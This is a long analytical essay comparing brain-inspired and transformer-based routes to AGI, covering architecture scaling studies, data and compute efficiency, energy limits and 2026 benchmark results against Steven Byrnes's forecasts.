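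The benefits varied by task. After the main stage of training, the hybrid scored 27.0 on mathematics against the transformer's 23.3, but 17.1 on programming against 19.6. The programming deficit disappeared on the main tests after further training. On RULER, which tests whether a model can use information from a long text, the hybrid was about 3 points worse at 4,000 tokens. At 64,000 tokens, the hybrid scored 76.9 and the transformer 70.9 when both used the same method of adapting to long texts. The hybrid scored 85.0 with another method.

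The replaced layers in Olmo 3 could look back only 4,096 tokens, so the experiment doesn't compare the hybrid with a transformer that uses full attention throughout. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) makes that comparison with smaller models. The loss curves of all its hybrids closely overlap with the full-attention curve. With limited training data, the designs differ considerably in how well they use long contexts, but these gaps shrink with more training.

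The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. With an exponent of 0.093, a design that needs 1.54 times as much computation to reach the same loss has a reducible loss only about 4% higher at the same budget. Two curves can therefore look almost identical even though one design needs substantially less computation. The studies also used different recurrent layers and model sizes, so some of the disagreement may be real.

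Full attention still seems hard to remove. *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) notes that purely linear models may lose some ability to retrieve information and connect distant parts of a text, so it focuses on choosing which layers should keep full attention. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) analyses the task of applying a series of functions one after another, like following a chain of cross-references, and finds that even exponentially more linear-attention layers can replace very little full attention on this task.

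Byrnes could describe the return of recurrence as convergence on the brain, and Cannell's objection to pure transformers now looks more reasonable than it did in 2022. But the successful hybrids also keep an exact record of thousands of earlier tokens, which no known part of the brain does. The best current designs combine methods that make up for each other's weaknesses, which is closer to Minsky's society of different processes than to a single principle.

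### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In 2025, Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient Intelligence, a start-up in Singapore, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, an explicit attempt to build a better network by copying the brain's organisation. It has two recurrent modules, one fast and one slow. The fast module takes several steps on the details of a problem, then the slow module updates the overall plan once, and the cycle repeats. The designers based this on evidence that higher regions of the cortex process information over longer periods.

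The model had 27 million parameters and learned from about 1,000 examples, with no training on internet text. Its designers reported a score of 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, well above some much larger language models of the time. Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a transformation, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), the puzzles require skills such as identifying objects, rotating and reflecting shapes, counting, and completing patterns. The hardest puzzles combine several rules.

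ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, gave the model puzzles that its designers had not seen. The model scored 32%, which was still impressive for such a small network. The foundation then removed or replaced parts of the system to find out which ones produced the result. When it replaced the two brain-inspired modules with an ordinary transformer of similar size, the score was within about 5 percentage points of the original.

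An outer loop, in which the model repeatedly feeds its draft answer back in to refine it, made a much larger difference. A single round of refinement raised the score by about 13 points. The choice of training data also mattered. The designers had trained the model on the worked examples that accompany the evaluation puzzles, though not on the answers it had to find. When ARC Prize trained it on only those examples, the score fell from 41% to 31%. Most of the model's success therefore came from learning the particular puzzles it would be tested on, and it showed little sign of a general skill that it could apply to new ones.

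Later models were simpler and did better. In October 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung published the Tiny Recursive Model, which applies one small network repeatedly. With 7 million parameters, it scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) also concludes that the gains in these models may come largely from recurrence rather than an explicit hierarchy. Leading language models have since scored far higher on the same test, but with vastly more data and computation.

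In these experiments, recurrence helped, but the division into fast and slow modules, the distinctive idea from neuroscience, contributed little. Recurrence is brain-like, but it is also a very general idea, since numerical methods for solving equations also improve an answer in repeated steps. How much recurrence helps depends on the task. Kaplan and colleagues found that transformers that reuse their layers predict text slightly better than ordinary ones with the same number of parameters, but need more computation per parameter. Tay and colleagues found such models difficult to scale up. Repeated passes seem to help most with puzzles that take many steps to solve and come with few examples.

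### Why the transformer won

Smith and colleagues conclude that computation and data mainly determine the performance of any sensibly designed model. The image results and the hybrids' overlapping loss curves fit this view. But it fails for LSTMs, which were a sensible design by the standards of 2016 and now need perhaps hundreds of times as much computation as a transformer. The claim can also become nearly circular if people call a design sensible only after it has worked at scale.

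The evidence from language models fits better with the view that a few changes matter a great deal and most matter little. This is encouraging for Byrnes, because if one change of architecture saved a factor of several hundred, another might too. But the transformer is an awkward precedent for his view, because it gained its advantage by removing the recurrence that made earlier language models more like brains.

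Sara Hooker, then at Google, proposed another explanation in a 2020 essay called *The Hardware Lottery*. She argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available chips and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Transformers are especially well suited to the graphics chips that helped neural networks succeed, because a transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at once.

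Hooker's argument explains why engineers abandoned LSTMs so quickly, but it can't directly explain the gap that Gundlach and colleagues measured. They counted arithmetic operations rather than hours, so their comparison didn't penalise LSTMs for leaving chips idle. Hardware could still have affected the gap indirectly, because researchers spend more time improving designs that run fast. Recurrence became popular again only after researchers found versions that could train in parallel. Smith and colleagues similarly note that their convolutional networks were optimised for one generation of Google's chips and performed worse on other devices.

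The fastest method may depend on the machine, as it does with the fast Fourier transform. If chips influence which design is best, an engineer's solution need not resemble the brain's. Neurons are slow, but billions of them can work at once, and the brain stores memories in the same connections that do the processing. A graphics chip multiplies large grids of numbers extremely fast but loses time when it has to fetch them from distant memory.

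These comparisons suggest that several architectures can work about equally well, but that not all can. Convolutional networks and transformers recognise images about equally well, and the compute that hybrids and pure transformers need to predict text equally well differs by at most a factor of about two. A difference of that size is unlikely to decide which design reaches AGI first. But many other designs fall further behind as compute grows, so a forecaster can't assume that any reasonable network would be good enough.

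### Learning algorithms nobody has tried

Nearly all these experiments change the architecture but keep the same basic learning algorithm. LSTMs, convolutional networks, transformers and hybrids all learn by gradient descent, which corrects errors gradually. Gundlach and colleagues compared two versions of gradient descent and found little difference in how they scaled, but that is a narrow test. Byrnes could therefore regard all these systems as minor variations on one kind of learner, and the cortex as another kind.

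The designs in these comparisons are also a biased sample. Researchers keep an architecture if it trains well by gradient descent on current chips. A network that needed a different learning rule would perform badly under those conditions, so they would probably discard it. Even a good alternative might look unimpressive at first, since the transformer's advantage over the LSTM is far smaller in small experiments than at large scale.

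The comparisons therefore can't rule out Byrnes's prediction that a new kind of AI will need a thousand times less training computation than the language models of 2022. They also can't rule out an equally good learning algorithm that is nothing like the brain's.

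## How brains and machines compare in data, computation and energy

The brain is the main reason to expect a large reduction in training computation. It learns a language from a tiny fraction of the text an LLM needs, and it runs on about 20 watts. A better learning algorithm could explain that efficiency, but so could prior knowledge, a larger network or different hardware. A machine can also often learn from less data by processing it more, which uses more computation and energy.

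### Words, pictures and the BabyLM contest

By age 12, a child has heard perhaps 100 million words. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, and Meta trained Llama 4 Scout on up to 40 trillion. At three-quarters of a word per token, those totals are between 110,000 and 300,000 times the number of words the child heard.

Since 2023 the BabyLM Challenge has invited researchers to train language models on 100 million words or fewer, including transcribed speech and children's books. The organisers test grammar and the understanding of short passages, and the winning design in the first round beat models trained on trillions of words on these tests. A network can therefore learn much of English grammar from the amount of language a child encounters, though these small models know few facts and can't do most of what people use LLMs for.

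The 2024 winner combined two training tasks, predicting the next word and filling in blanks. The organisers also found that entries using more computation tended to score higher, and in 2025 they limited entrants to ten passes over the text. Training on easy text before hard text, an obvious way to imitate childhood, has mostly not helped.

Children also see, hear and touch the things that words refer to. In 2006 Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second to the brain. Allowing for the overlap between the two eyes, that is about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits received while awake by age 12. Forty trillion tokens of text hold about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits after compression, so the child has received roughly 15 times as much information as the LLM. In June 2026 a critic of Byrnes used this estimate to argue that much of the gap in data comes from an unfair comparison.

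Byrnes replied that people born blind, and even deafblind people, are about as intelligent as anyone else, although they miss nearly all of that information. This is a strong argument against the idea that the quantity of sensory data explains human learning, but a weaker one against the idea that some experience of the physical world helps, since a deafblind child still handles objects and moves among them. So far, researchers have had trouble showing that such experience helps machines. In the 2024 BabyLM round, one track let entrants train on pictures as well as text, and nobody beat the organisers' baseline models, though captioned photographs are a poor substitute for a child's experience of the world.

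### What a learner already knows

Prior knowledge can make a learner look efficient even if its learning method is ordinary. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues tested this with a simple video game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids dangers and collects a key. They made several versions with the same underlying structure but without some of the cues people rely on. In one, plain blocks replaced the recognisable objects. In others, a busy texture hid which surfaces a player could stand on, ladders no longer looked alike, or the game was turned on its side.

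People finished the original game in under 2 minutes. When the researchers hid the main cues about objects all at once, people took more than 20 minutes, explored almost at random and often had to memorise the route. An artificial agent driven by curiosity, tested on a smaller game, was largely unaffected by most of these changes because it had never used the cues. It slowed down, however, when things of the same kind no longer looked alike.

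The players in the hardest version still knew that objects persist and that actions have effects, so the tenfold slowdown probably understates how much prior knowledge helps. However, the experiment doesn't show that an artificial network with the same knowledge would learn as fast as a person. It also doesn't show how people got that knowledge, which a theory of a universal learner would have to explain.

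Pedro Tsividis and colleagues tried supplying the knowledge directly. Their 2021 program, EMPA, has built-in assumptions that a game consists of objects, that some objects are agents with goals, and that rules govern what happens when objects touch. It receives a list of the objects on the screen, so it doesn't have to learn to recognize them from the image. It then infers which rules fit what has happened, takes actions to test the rules that are still uncertain, and plans by simulating the game. On 90 games in the style of the Atari console, EMPA learned about as quickly as people did, within minutes of play.

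EMPA contains no neural network. It learns by searching for short programs that describe the game, which makes it quite different from both an LLM and any standard model of the cortex. More than one learning method can therefore reach human-like efficiency in these games, once somebody has supplied suitable assumptions. Byrnes could answer that supplying them is the hard part, and that a brain has to find most of them for itself. In 2023 Momchil Tomov and colleagues reported brain-scan evidence that people playing such games keep and revise something like EMPA's rules. A 2025 successor called TheoryCoder uses an LLM to write the rules as programs, which saves the researchers some work but brings in everything the LLM learned from human text.

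A teenager needs about 30 hours of practice to learn to drive, while Waymo's cars have driven some 200 million miles without a driver. The critic objected that the teenager has also had nearly two decades of general experience. Byrnes agreed, and asked instead for a general learning algorithm that could spend the equivalent of 18 years on videos, books and virtual worlds, then learn to drive in 30 hours. He thinks companies would have used such an algorithm if one existed, because it would have been far easier than what they did.

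The critic gave about a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing system could learn to drive as well as a person from roughly two years of varied driving. The larger system would need over a thousand times the 16 gigabytes of memory in a Tesla's onboard computer. This requirement would explain why no carmaker has shipped such a system, but not why nobody has demonstrated one in a data centre. Two years of driving is also far more than 30 hours. Byrnes's challenge still stands, although it shows only that something is missing, which could be an algorithm, a good combination of known methods, or scale.

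### Two hours of Atari

Deep learning can be quite efficient with data when researchers design it to be. The Atari 100K test gives a program 100,000 decisions in each of 26 games, about two hours of play, and compares its score with that of people who practised for a similar time. In 2023 Max Schwarzer and colleagues introduced BBF ("bigger, better, faster"), which starts with no knowledge of any game. BBF uses a larger network than earlier programs, makes eight training updates for each decision, and periodically resets part of the network so that it doesn't rely too heavily on its early experience. On a scale where the human score is 1, the middle half of its results averaged 1.045.

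Each update uses 32 stored sequences of play, so BBF trains on a typical moment of its two hours of experience more than 250 times. It can learn from little data partly because it uses a lot of computation.

Unlike BBF, EfficientZero V2 (2024) learns a model of the game and uses it to plan ahead. Its mean score was 2.43 and its median 1.29, but it beat people in only 15 of the 26 games. It scored about 112,000 in Crazy Climber, against 36,000 for people. In Private Eye, where rewards are rare and a player has to explore for a long time, it scored about 100, against nearly 70,000 for people. Human players probably did better there because they already knew what a detective might look for.

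Learning inside a simulation can further reduce the real experience a program needs. In 2025 Danijar Hafner and colleagues at DeepMind trained Dreamer 4 on 2,500 hours of recorded Minecraft play. It practised only in its own simulation of the game and became the first program to obtain diamonds without playing the real game during training. Language models can also learn more from a fixed amount of text. Zitong Yang and colleagues trained a model to write new documents based on related ones in the same collection, then added its output to the training data. This gave up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much original text would have given.

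Byrnes thinks such methods don't address what matters in the comparison with people. AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, played about 40 million games against itself. He would still consider the 40 million important even if it had learned the rules from 100 real games and imagined the rest. Imagined practice also has a downside for people, who have to stop paying attention to something else while they replay a game mentally.

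Cannell, who is much more impressed by deep learning, noticed the same gap. In *Brain Efficiency*, he estimates that a professional Go player plays about 40,000 games in ten years of training, and he argues that AlphaZero needed about the same number to match a champion. But his figures for AlphaZero, 100,000 updates on about 4,000 positions each, multiply to 400 million positions, not the 4 million he gives. At a hundred positions a game, that is about 4 million games, a hundred times as many as the professional plays. Cannell concedes that brains learn more from each imagined position. Chips run about a million times faster than neurons, so a program that learned as much from each step as a person does would need about five minutes to match ten years of training.

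Size may account for part of what remains. The human brain has something like 150 trillion synapses, and larger networks need less data to reach the same loss. The formula that DeepMind researchers fitted in 2022, as Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues corrected it in 2024, is

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens has a loss of about 1.97. According to the formula, an infinitely large model would still need about 190 billion tokens to match it, so size alone can save only a factor of about seven. With the 100 million words a child hears, even the infinite model would have a loss above 4. The formula assumes that each token is new and that nothing but text is available, and the calculation takes it far outside the range of the experiments. Even so, it suggests that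 a brain is not simply an enormous LLM.

Byrnes reaches the same conclusion for other reasons. He accepts that the story of the brain as a huge LLM "hangs together", but points out that brains keep learning throughout life, that they don't learn by directly imitating a target output as LLMs do, and that the circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a transformer. These differences support his view that the brain uses a different algorithm, but they don't show that only the brain's algorithm would close the gap. BBF, EfficientZero V2 and EMPA each narrowed it in a different way.

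### A lifetime of computation

Byrnes bases his expectation that AGI will need little computation more on estimates of how much the brain computes than on data efficiency. Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, published the best-known estimates in 2020. One of his methods starts with 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each passing on 0.1 to 1 spikes a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of one spike at one synapse, matching the brain takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second.

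Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a middle value of 10¹⁵ operations a second gives 10²⁴ operations for a person's upbringing. Ajeya Cotra, then also at Open Philanthropy, used this figure as one of several guides in her 2020 forecast of when AI would transform the economy. She multiplied it by about 1,000, because human inventions usually start out less efficient than their biological counterparts, and gave the result a 5% weight.

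| Assumption | Operations per second | Operations in 10⁹ seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low end | 10¹³ | 10²² |
| Carlsmith, middle | 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ |
| Carlsmith, high end | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| Middle value with Cotra's factor of 1,000 | 10¹⁸ | 10²⁷ |
| Byrnes's upper limit | 10¹⁴ | 10²³ |
| Byrnes's limit with a further hundredfold saving | 10¹² | 10²¹ |

The estimates in the table differ by a factor of a million. OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ operations to train GPT-3, which it announced in 2020, and Google used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ for PaLM in 2022. Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ for the largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, and Epoch AI estimated about 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025. Training runs have therefore exceeded every estimate in the table except the one with Cotra's penalty.

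Cotra thought a low requirement was unlikely, partly because several companies could already have afforded that much computation and none had built transformative AI. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, Byrnes answers that companies can't run an algorithm that hasn't been discovered. He also thinks the factor of 1,000 counts the same inefficiency twice, because Carlsmith had already translated the brain's activity into operations on a chip.

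His first answer is logically sound, but it makes the lifetime estimate less useful as evidence. If AGI had appeared at 10²⁴ operations, the estimate would have seemed to predict it. Its absence at that scale could mean that the right algorithm is undiscovered, that the estimate is a thousand times too low, or that a fair total should include some of the work evolution did before birth. The genome can store only a limited amount of what evolution found, but even a compact set of good starting assumptions might take a lot of computation to find.

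Brains and AI systems also differ in how they divide computation between learning and working. Raising a child to be a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain activity as one year of that engineer's work. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, put the corresponding ratio for AI at several hundred million. Some people explain the difference by saying that a brain-sized network would ideally learn for millions of years, but humans don't live that long. Byrnes sees some truth in that but suspects the cortex learns so differently that the usual relation between network size and training data doesn't apply.

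### One gaming GPU

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that one consumer graphics card (GPU) could train a human-level AGI from scratch and then run it at human speed. He makes a fuller case in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), where he gives a 75% chance that a PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090 could run one. The estimate is for about three years after people learn how to build AGI, which allows time for considerable refinement.

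Byrnes takes the lower end of Carlsmith's range for each step, which gives at most 10¹⁴ operations a second. The RTX 4090 can perform about 8 × 10¹³. He then suggests that it is reasonable to lower the estimate further, perhaps a hundredfold, because running an algorithm directly takes far less computation than simulating the neurons that run it. He compares this to emulators for the Super Nintendo, a game console from 1990. A nearly perfect emulator needed a 3-gigahertz PC, with 120 times the clock speed of the 25-megahertz machines that ran good-enough versions in the 1990s.

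His estimate for training depends heavily on the further hundredfold saving. He predicts a thousandfold reduction from the LLMs of 2022, which, measured against PaLM, would mean about 2.5 × 10²¹ operations, or roughly a year on one RTX 4090. But 10¹⁴ operations a second for 30 years comes to about 10²³, only 25 times fewer than PaLM. Reaching a factor of 1,000 would take a further fortyfold saving, so he has to rely on the hundredfold figure, which he says he is "stating without justification". The console example shows that such savings are possible when programmers understand what the original machine does, but not how large they would be for the cortex.

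Memory is a second weak point. Byrnes first argued that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of information, which fits easily in the card's 24 gigabytes. In 2024, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books, Byrnes raised his limit to 100 gigabytes but kept his headline probabilities. If the true figure is near the new limit, the information would not fit on the card, and a program that fetched it from elsewhere in the PC would run much more slowly.

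Cannell thinks the brain needs its synapses as memory. At about 5 bits each, 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses hold 10¹⁵ bits, so he calculates that an AGI would need around 1,000 GPUs to fit in memory. Those GPUs could run about 1,000 copies at once. He estimates that training such a group of copies would take about a month and cost about $1 million, far less than today's largest training runs.

A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* objected that the RTX 4090 reaches its top speed only when multiplying large, dense matrices. Brain activity is sparse, since a typical neuron is silent most of the time. A program that updated all 10¹⁴ synapses 100 times a second, active or not, would perform 10¹⁶ operations a second, over 100 times what the card can manage. Updating only the active synapses would take far less arithmetic, but the program would repeatedly have to wait for data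 scattered across memory. Byrnes would reply that a good programmer would rearrange the algorithm to suit the chip, but nobody can check that without knowing the algorithm.

Known ways of learning from less data, such as planning, imagined practice and repeated study, take more computation for each piece of real experience. The critic therefore thought training AGI would need at least 1,000 times the computation that the best consumer GPU could offer, though running a trained one might need much less. That argument assumes that future methods will resemble current ones, which Byrnes denies. His claim could be true, but only if the questions about spikes, memory, sparsity and implementation all have favourable answers, so a probability of 75% seems high on the published evidence.

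### Energy and the limits of physics

In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell argues from physics that if brains are already about as efficient as any practical computer can be, then AGI "necessarily becomes neuromorphic or brain-like", because physical law requires efficient intelligence to take that form. Neuromorphic hardware stores and processes information in the same place, as synapses do.

The basic constraint is the Landauer limit, the least heat a computer must give off when it erases one bit. At room temperature it is about 0.018 electronvolts. Cannell argues that a practical device needs about 1 electronvolt to switch reliably, and that a signal in a wire or nerve fibre needs about the same for every nanometre it travels. The brain has around a billion metres of fibres, or 10¹⁸ nanometres. If each fibre carries about 10 bits a second, signalling takes at least about 1 watt. He adds at most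 another watt for the synapses and compares the total with the 10 watts he attributes to the brain. The brain would then use no more than about ten times the minimum power.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* rejects most of these steps. Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, but none for moving it. The extra energy that makes a switch reliable need not turn into heat, because a suitable machine could recover most of it. Cannell also assumes that a synapse multiplies two numbers by using many charged particles, which takes about 6,000 electronvolts for 8-bit precision. The theoretical minimum for a digital multiplication is below 0.32 electronvolts, nearly 20,000 times less.

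Cannell replied that conventional computers and brains both lose this energy, and that machines able to recover it may never be practical. He agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation". That narrower claim may well be right, but it depends on what engineers can build, not on physical law alone.

Even the narrower claim concerns the energy used by each operation, not the number of operations a task takes. A chip whose operations were perfectly efficient would still waste most of its energy if it sorted a long list by a slow method. Cannell therefore needs a separate argument that the brain's algorithms are efficient. He points out that people recognise objects in as little as a tenth of a second, while each stage of processing takes about 10 milliseconds. The brain must therefore finish in around a dozen steps, and it would be hard to design a much shorter sequence. He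 extends this conclusion to thought in general because he believes the learning algorithm in the visual cortex is the same as everywhere else. But a learning algorithm could find short sequences of steps for vision and still be a poor way to do physics. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* doubted that efficient hardware was the important step, and expected progress to begin with algorithms as capable as the brain's.

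Even if the brain is near the limit in both respects, Cannell still has to answer Byrnes's question about why a wildly different algorithm couldn't reach that limit too. His calculations don't answer it, because they give the same minimum energy use for every conventional design, brain-like or not.

The limit Cannell calculates also depends on the brain's circumstances. He describes the brain as about as efficient as a conventional learning machine can be with 10 watts of power, a surface it can keep cool, and about 10 billion moments of experience. A company building AGI faces none of these restrictions. A 700-watt chip may cost around $30,000, while its electricity for four years costs about $2,500 at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. Cannell has accepted that energy is not the main constraint on early AGI, though he expects it to matter more as chips become cheaper.

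His own figures show how a different design could suit different hardware. An ordinary GPU keeps most of its data in separate memory chips about 3 centimetres away. Moving 10¹⁵ bits that far takes about 3,000 joules, so a single artificial brain that read all its connections 100 times a second would use 300 kilowatts. If 1,000 copies shared each reading, each would use about 300 watts. An efficient AGI on such chips would therefore be a large group of minds with the same connections, all thinking in step, an arrangement no animal could have evolved.

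## What AI systems and rival research programmes have shown so far

Byrnes made three forecasts in *Foom & Doom 1* in June 2025, and events have begun to test some of them. He expects that LLMs will never reach superintelligence, by which he means working things out much better and faster than humans in essentially every field. He expects a different kind of AI to reach it in "probably 5 to 25 years", or between 2030 and 2050. He also expects that once this new kind of AI does anything impressive, making it superintelligent will take very little further research, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years. By his reading, *AI 2027*, a widely discussed scenario from the AI Futures Project, puts the same step at millions of person-years.

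Byrnes uses "LLM" broadly to include models that handle images as well as text, models with extra training by reinforcement learning, and models that use tools or run inside software that organises their work. He thinks none of these additions will be enough, "not soon, not ever". He doesn't defend this belief in print, and he accepts that he could be wrong.

His test for AGI is still whether an AI can found and grow a billion-dollar company with no human help. He thinks LLMs can do narrow parts of this work, but that people still have to assign the tasks and keep the project on course. No developer has reported an AI that passes. This is only weak evidence that current AI can't, because most human founders fail too, and companies usually take years to grow so large, so a capable system released in 2026 would have barely started.

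In June 2026 Byrnes made his first forecast harder to refute. He said he regretted writing about LLMs reaching a "plateau", and compared LLMs to chess engines. Each version of Stockfish easily beats the last, but no chess engine is going to take over the world. LLMs could likewise keep improving at some things and stay bad at others that matter more. In the comments on *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), he describes what they lack as a certain kind of "figuring things out", especially over long periods, but admits he finds it tricky to turn this into predictions about particular tasks. A rising test score is therefore evidence against his forecast only if the test measures that ability.

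### Long tasks and messy work

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. The horizon of the best models has recently doubled about every four months, or roughly eightfold a year. By May 2026 the best models had reached the limit of METR's tasks, and METR warned it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

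*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, was published on 20 November. It added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

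Equal proportional increases in an AI's time horizon don't always reflect equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take a person 2 minutes are nearly as hard for an AI as tasks that take 30. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Time horizons overstated some of the earlier progress, but this doesn't apply to the more recent progress on longer tasks.

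Progress looks slower when measured on real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. From June to October 2026, the length of task that AI could complete with 80% success in OpenAI's own work grew far more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. Naam thinks benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a computer has to be able to mark the answers. He has little comparable data from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, so he may be missing some of the fastest progress.

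Byrnes expects roughly this gap between checkable tasks and judgment. But if the horizon kept doubling every four months from 16 hours in May 2026, it would reach 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work, after nine doublings, in the spring of 2029. If that progress also carried over to messy work, LLMs could be attempting his company test before the period in which he expects the new kind of AI begins. Naam's data suggest that the progress is not carrying over fully so far.

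### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, comes closer to testing the ability Byrnes has in mind. It consists of small, unfamiliar games without instructions, so a player has to find out what the controls do and how to win. People can solve all of them. At release, the best score by a leading model was 0.5%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. The same model scored 99.9% on a second harness with features OpenAI had designed to manage what the model keeps in its working text. ARC Prize treats the lower figure as the fair comparison with other models, and says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

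These results count against Byrnes more directly than longer programming tasks do, because working out the rules of an unfamiliar game is a small example of figuring things out. They don't refute him, since each game is short and has a definite way to win, and he stresses what people can do over months or years. The higher score came from better memory management, which made up most of the shortfall without any change to the model, so at least some of an LLM's weaknesses come from the software around it. Byrnes could reply that OpenAI's engineers had to design that software, whereas a person needs no such help.

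### Mathematics and the limits of imitation

OpenAI's work on matrix multiplication in October 2026 showed that LLM-based systems can contribute to research mathematics. Byrnes accepts that such results are new but thinks they add little to what mathematicians already understand. He discusses an LLM's result on the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians could follow the solution with concepts they already had. He compares understanding it to learning a stranger's name, and contrasts it with the years a student spends mastering a new field.

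Byrnes uses AlphaZero as an example of what learning from reward can do without human knowledge. In 72 hours of training, it surpassed everything chess and Go players had worked out over centuries. An LLM instead takes in the structure people have built and, in his view, adjusts it slightly.

A commenter objected that most mathematical discoveries consist of a small new idea that rearranges familiar ones. Byrnes replied that many such small steps took number theory from nothing to some of the most abstract mathematics there is. Mathematicians did this as a group over 200 years, but no individual mathematician has done it, so it is a very demanding standard for one training run. The results show that LLMs can do more than repeat what they have read. They don't show whether an LLM could build a new field by itself, and mathematics suits LLMs unusually well because a computer can often check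 the proof.

### Progress on AI itself

METR researchers examined Anthropic's internal data between 12 August and 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. If both central estimates are right, progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

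METR gave several reasons for caution. The index it used covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's staff said that AI mostly assisted them and seldom did research on its own. In informal polls, they guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR considered this very weak evidence. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, saying the material could help other developers, so outsiders must rely heavily on METR's judgment.

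In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi reads the report as a sign that AI may soon, perhaps within a year, improve itself with little human help. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months but was not confident about this. Zvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

Byrnes expects LLMs to help researchers in much the way that Google and PyTorch, a standard programming library, have. The METR report casts some doubt on that comparison, because a tool responsible for most of a doubling in speed is a very large help. The report affects his main forecast less, because METR measured how quickly LLMs were getting better at checkable tasks, and he never denied that they would improve. Nobody has measured whether AI also speeds up the search for a different learning algorithm.

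### Are LLMs becoming more brain-like?

Byrnes's main criterion for a brain-like algorithm is that it uses actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning. LLM developers now use a great deal of reinforcement learning, rewarding a model when it solves problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and programming. Their systems might therefore seem to be moving towards meeting Byrnes's criterion.

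However, some of the most popular methods leave out the critic, so no part of the system estimates how well an answer is going before it is complete. DeepSeek trained its R1 model this way in 2025. Suppose a model writes four answers to a problem, two of them right, and receives rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. Training compares each reward with the average, 0.5, and makes each step of the right answers more likely and each step of the wrong ones less likely. *RL in Name Only* argues that this kind of training hardly needs the machinery of reinforcement learning, because the model's "situation" is just the text it has produced so far and every step gets an equal share of the credit for the outcome.

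Byrnes thinks LLMs still get most of their abilities from imitating human text. He suggests that even if reinforcement learning used half the computing power in training, it might supply only 0.01% of the information the model absorbs. In his invented example, imitation raises a model's chance of solving a problem from almost nothing to 0.1%, which corresponds to 322 bits of information. Reinforcement learning then raises the chance to 90%, which makes success 900 times as likely but corresponds to only about 10 bits.

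A modest change in a model can look like a new ability when a problem takes many steps. If a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 10% of the time, it will solve the problem about once in 10²⁰ attempts. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it will succeed in about 36% of attempts. Byrnes thinks this may explain some reports of reinforcement learning producing entirely new solutions. As further evidence, he notes that models still reason in fairly readable language, although the reward doesn't require it.

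Byrnes's argument about where the abilities come from is plausible, but counting bits of information doesn't show how important that information is. A commenter pointed out that 500 lines of code can define a complete reinforcement learning program, while a model may use as much information to remember what a local bakery sells. A small amount of information about how to reason could matter more than a vast number of facts. Byrnes accepts that reinforcement learning makes a great practical difference.

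Evidence is mixed on whether LLMs have a model of the world. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, describes two experiments. A network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello developed an internal picture of the board. Networks trained on driving directions in New York predicted turns almost perfectly, but their internal maps contained impossible streets. The brain keeps learning, whereas an LLM's connections normally stay fixed after training. An LLM can save notes and read them later, but writing down how to do something, such as ride a bicycle, is different from learning to do it.

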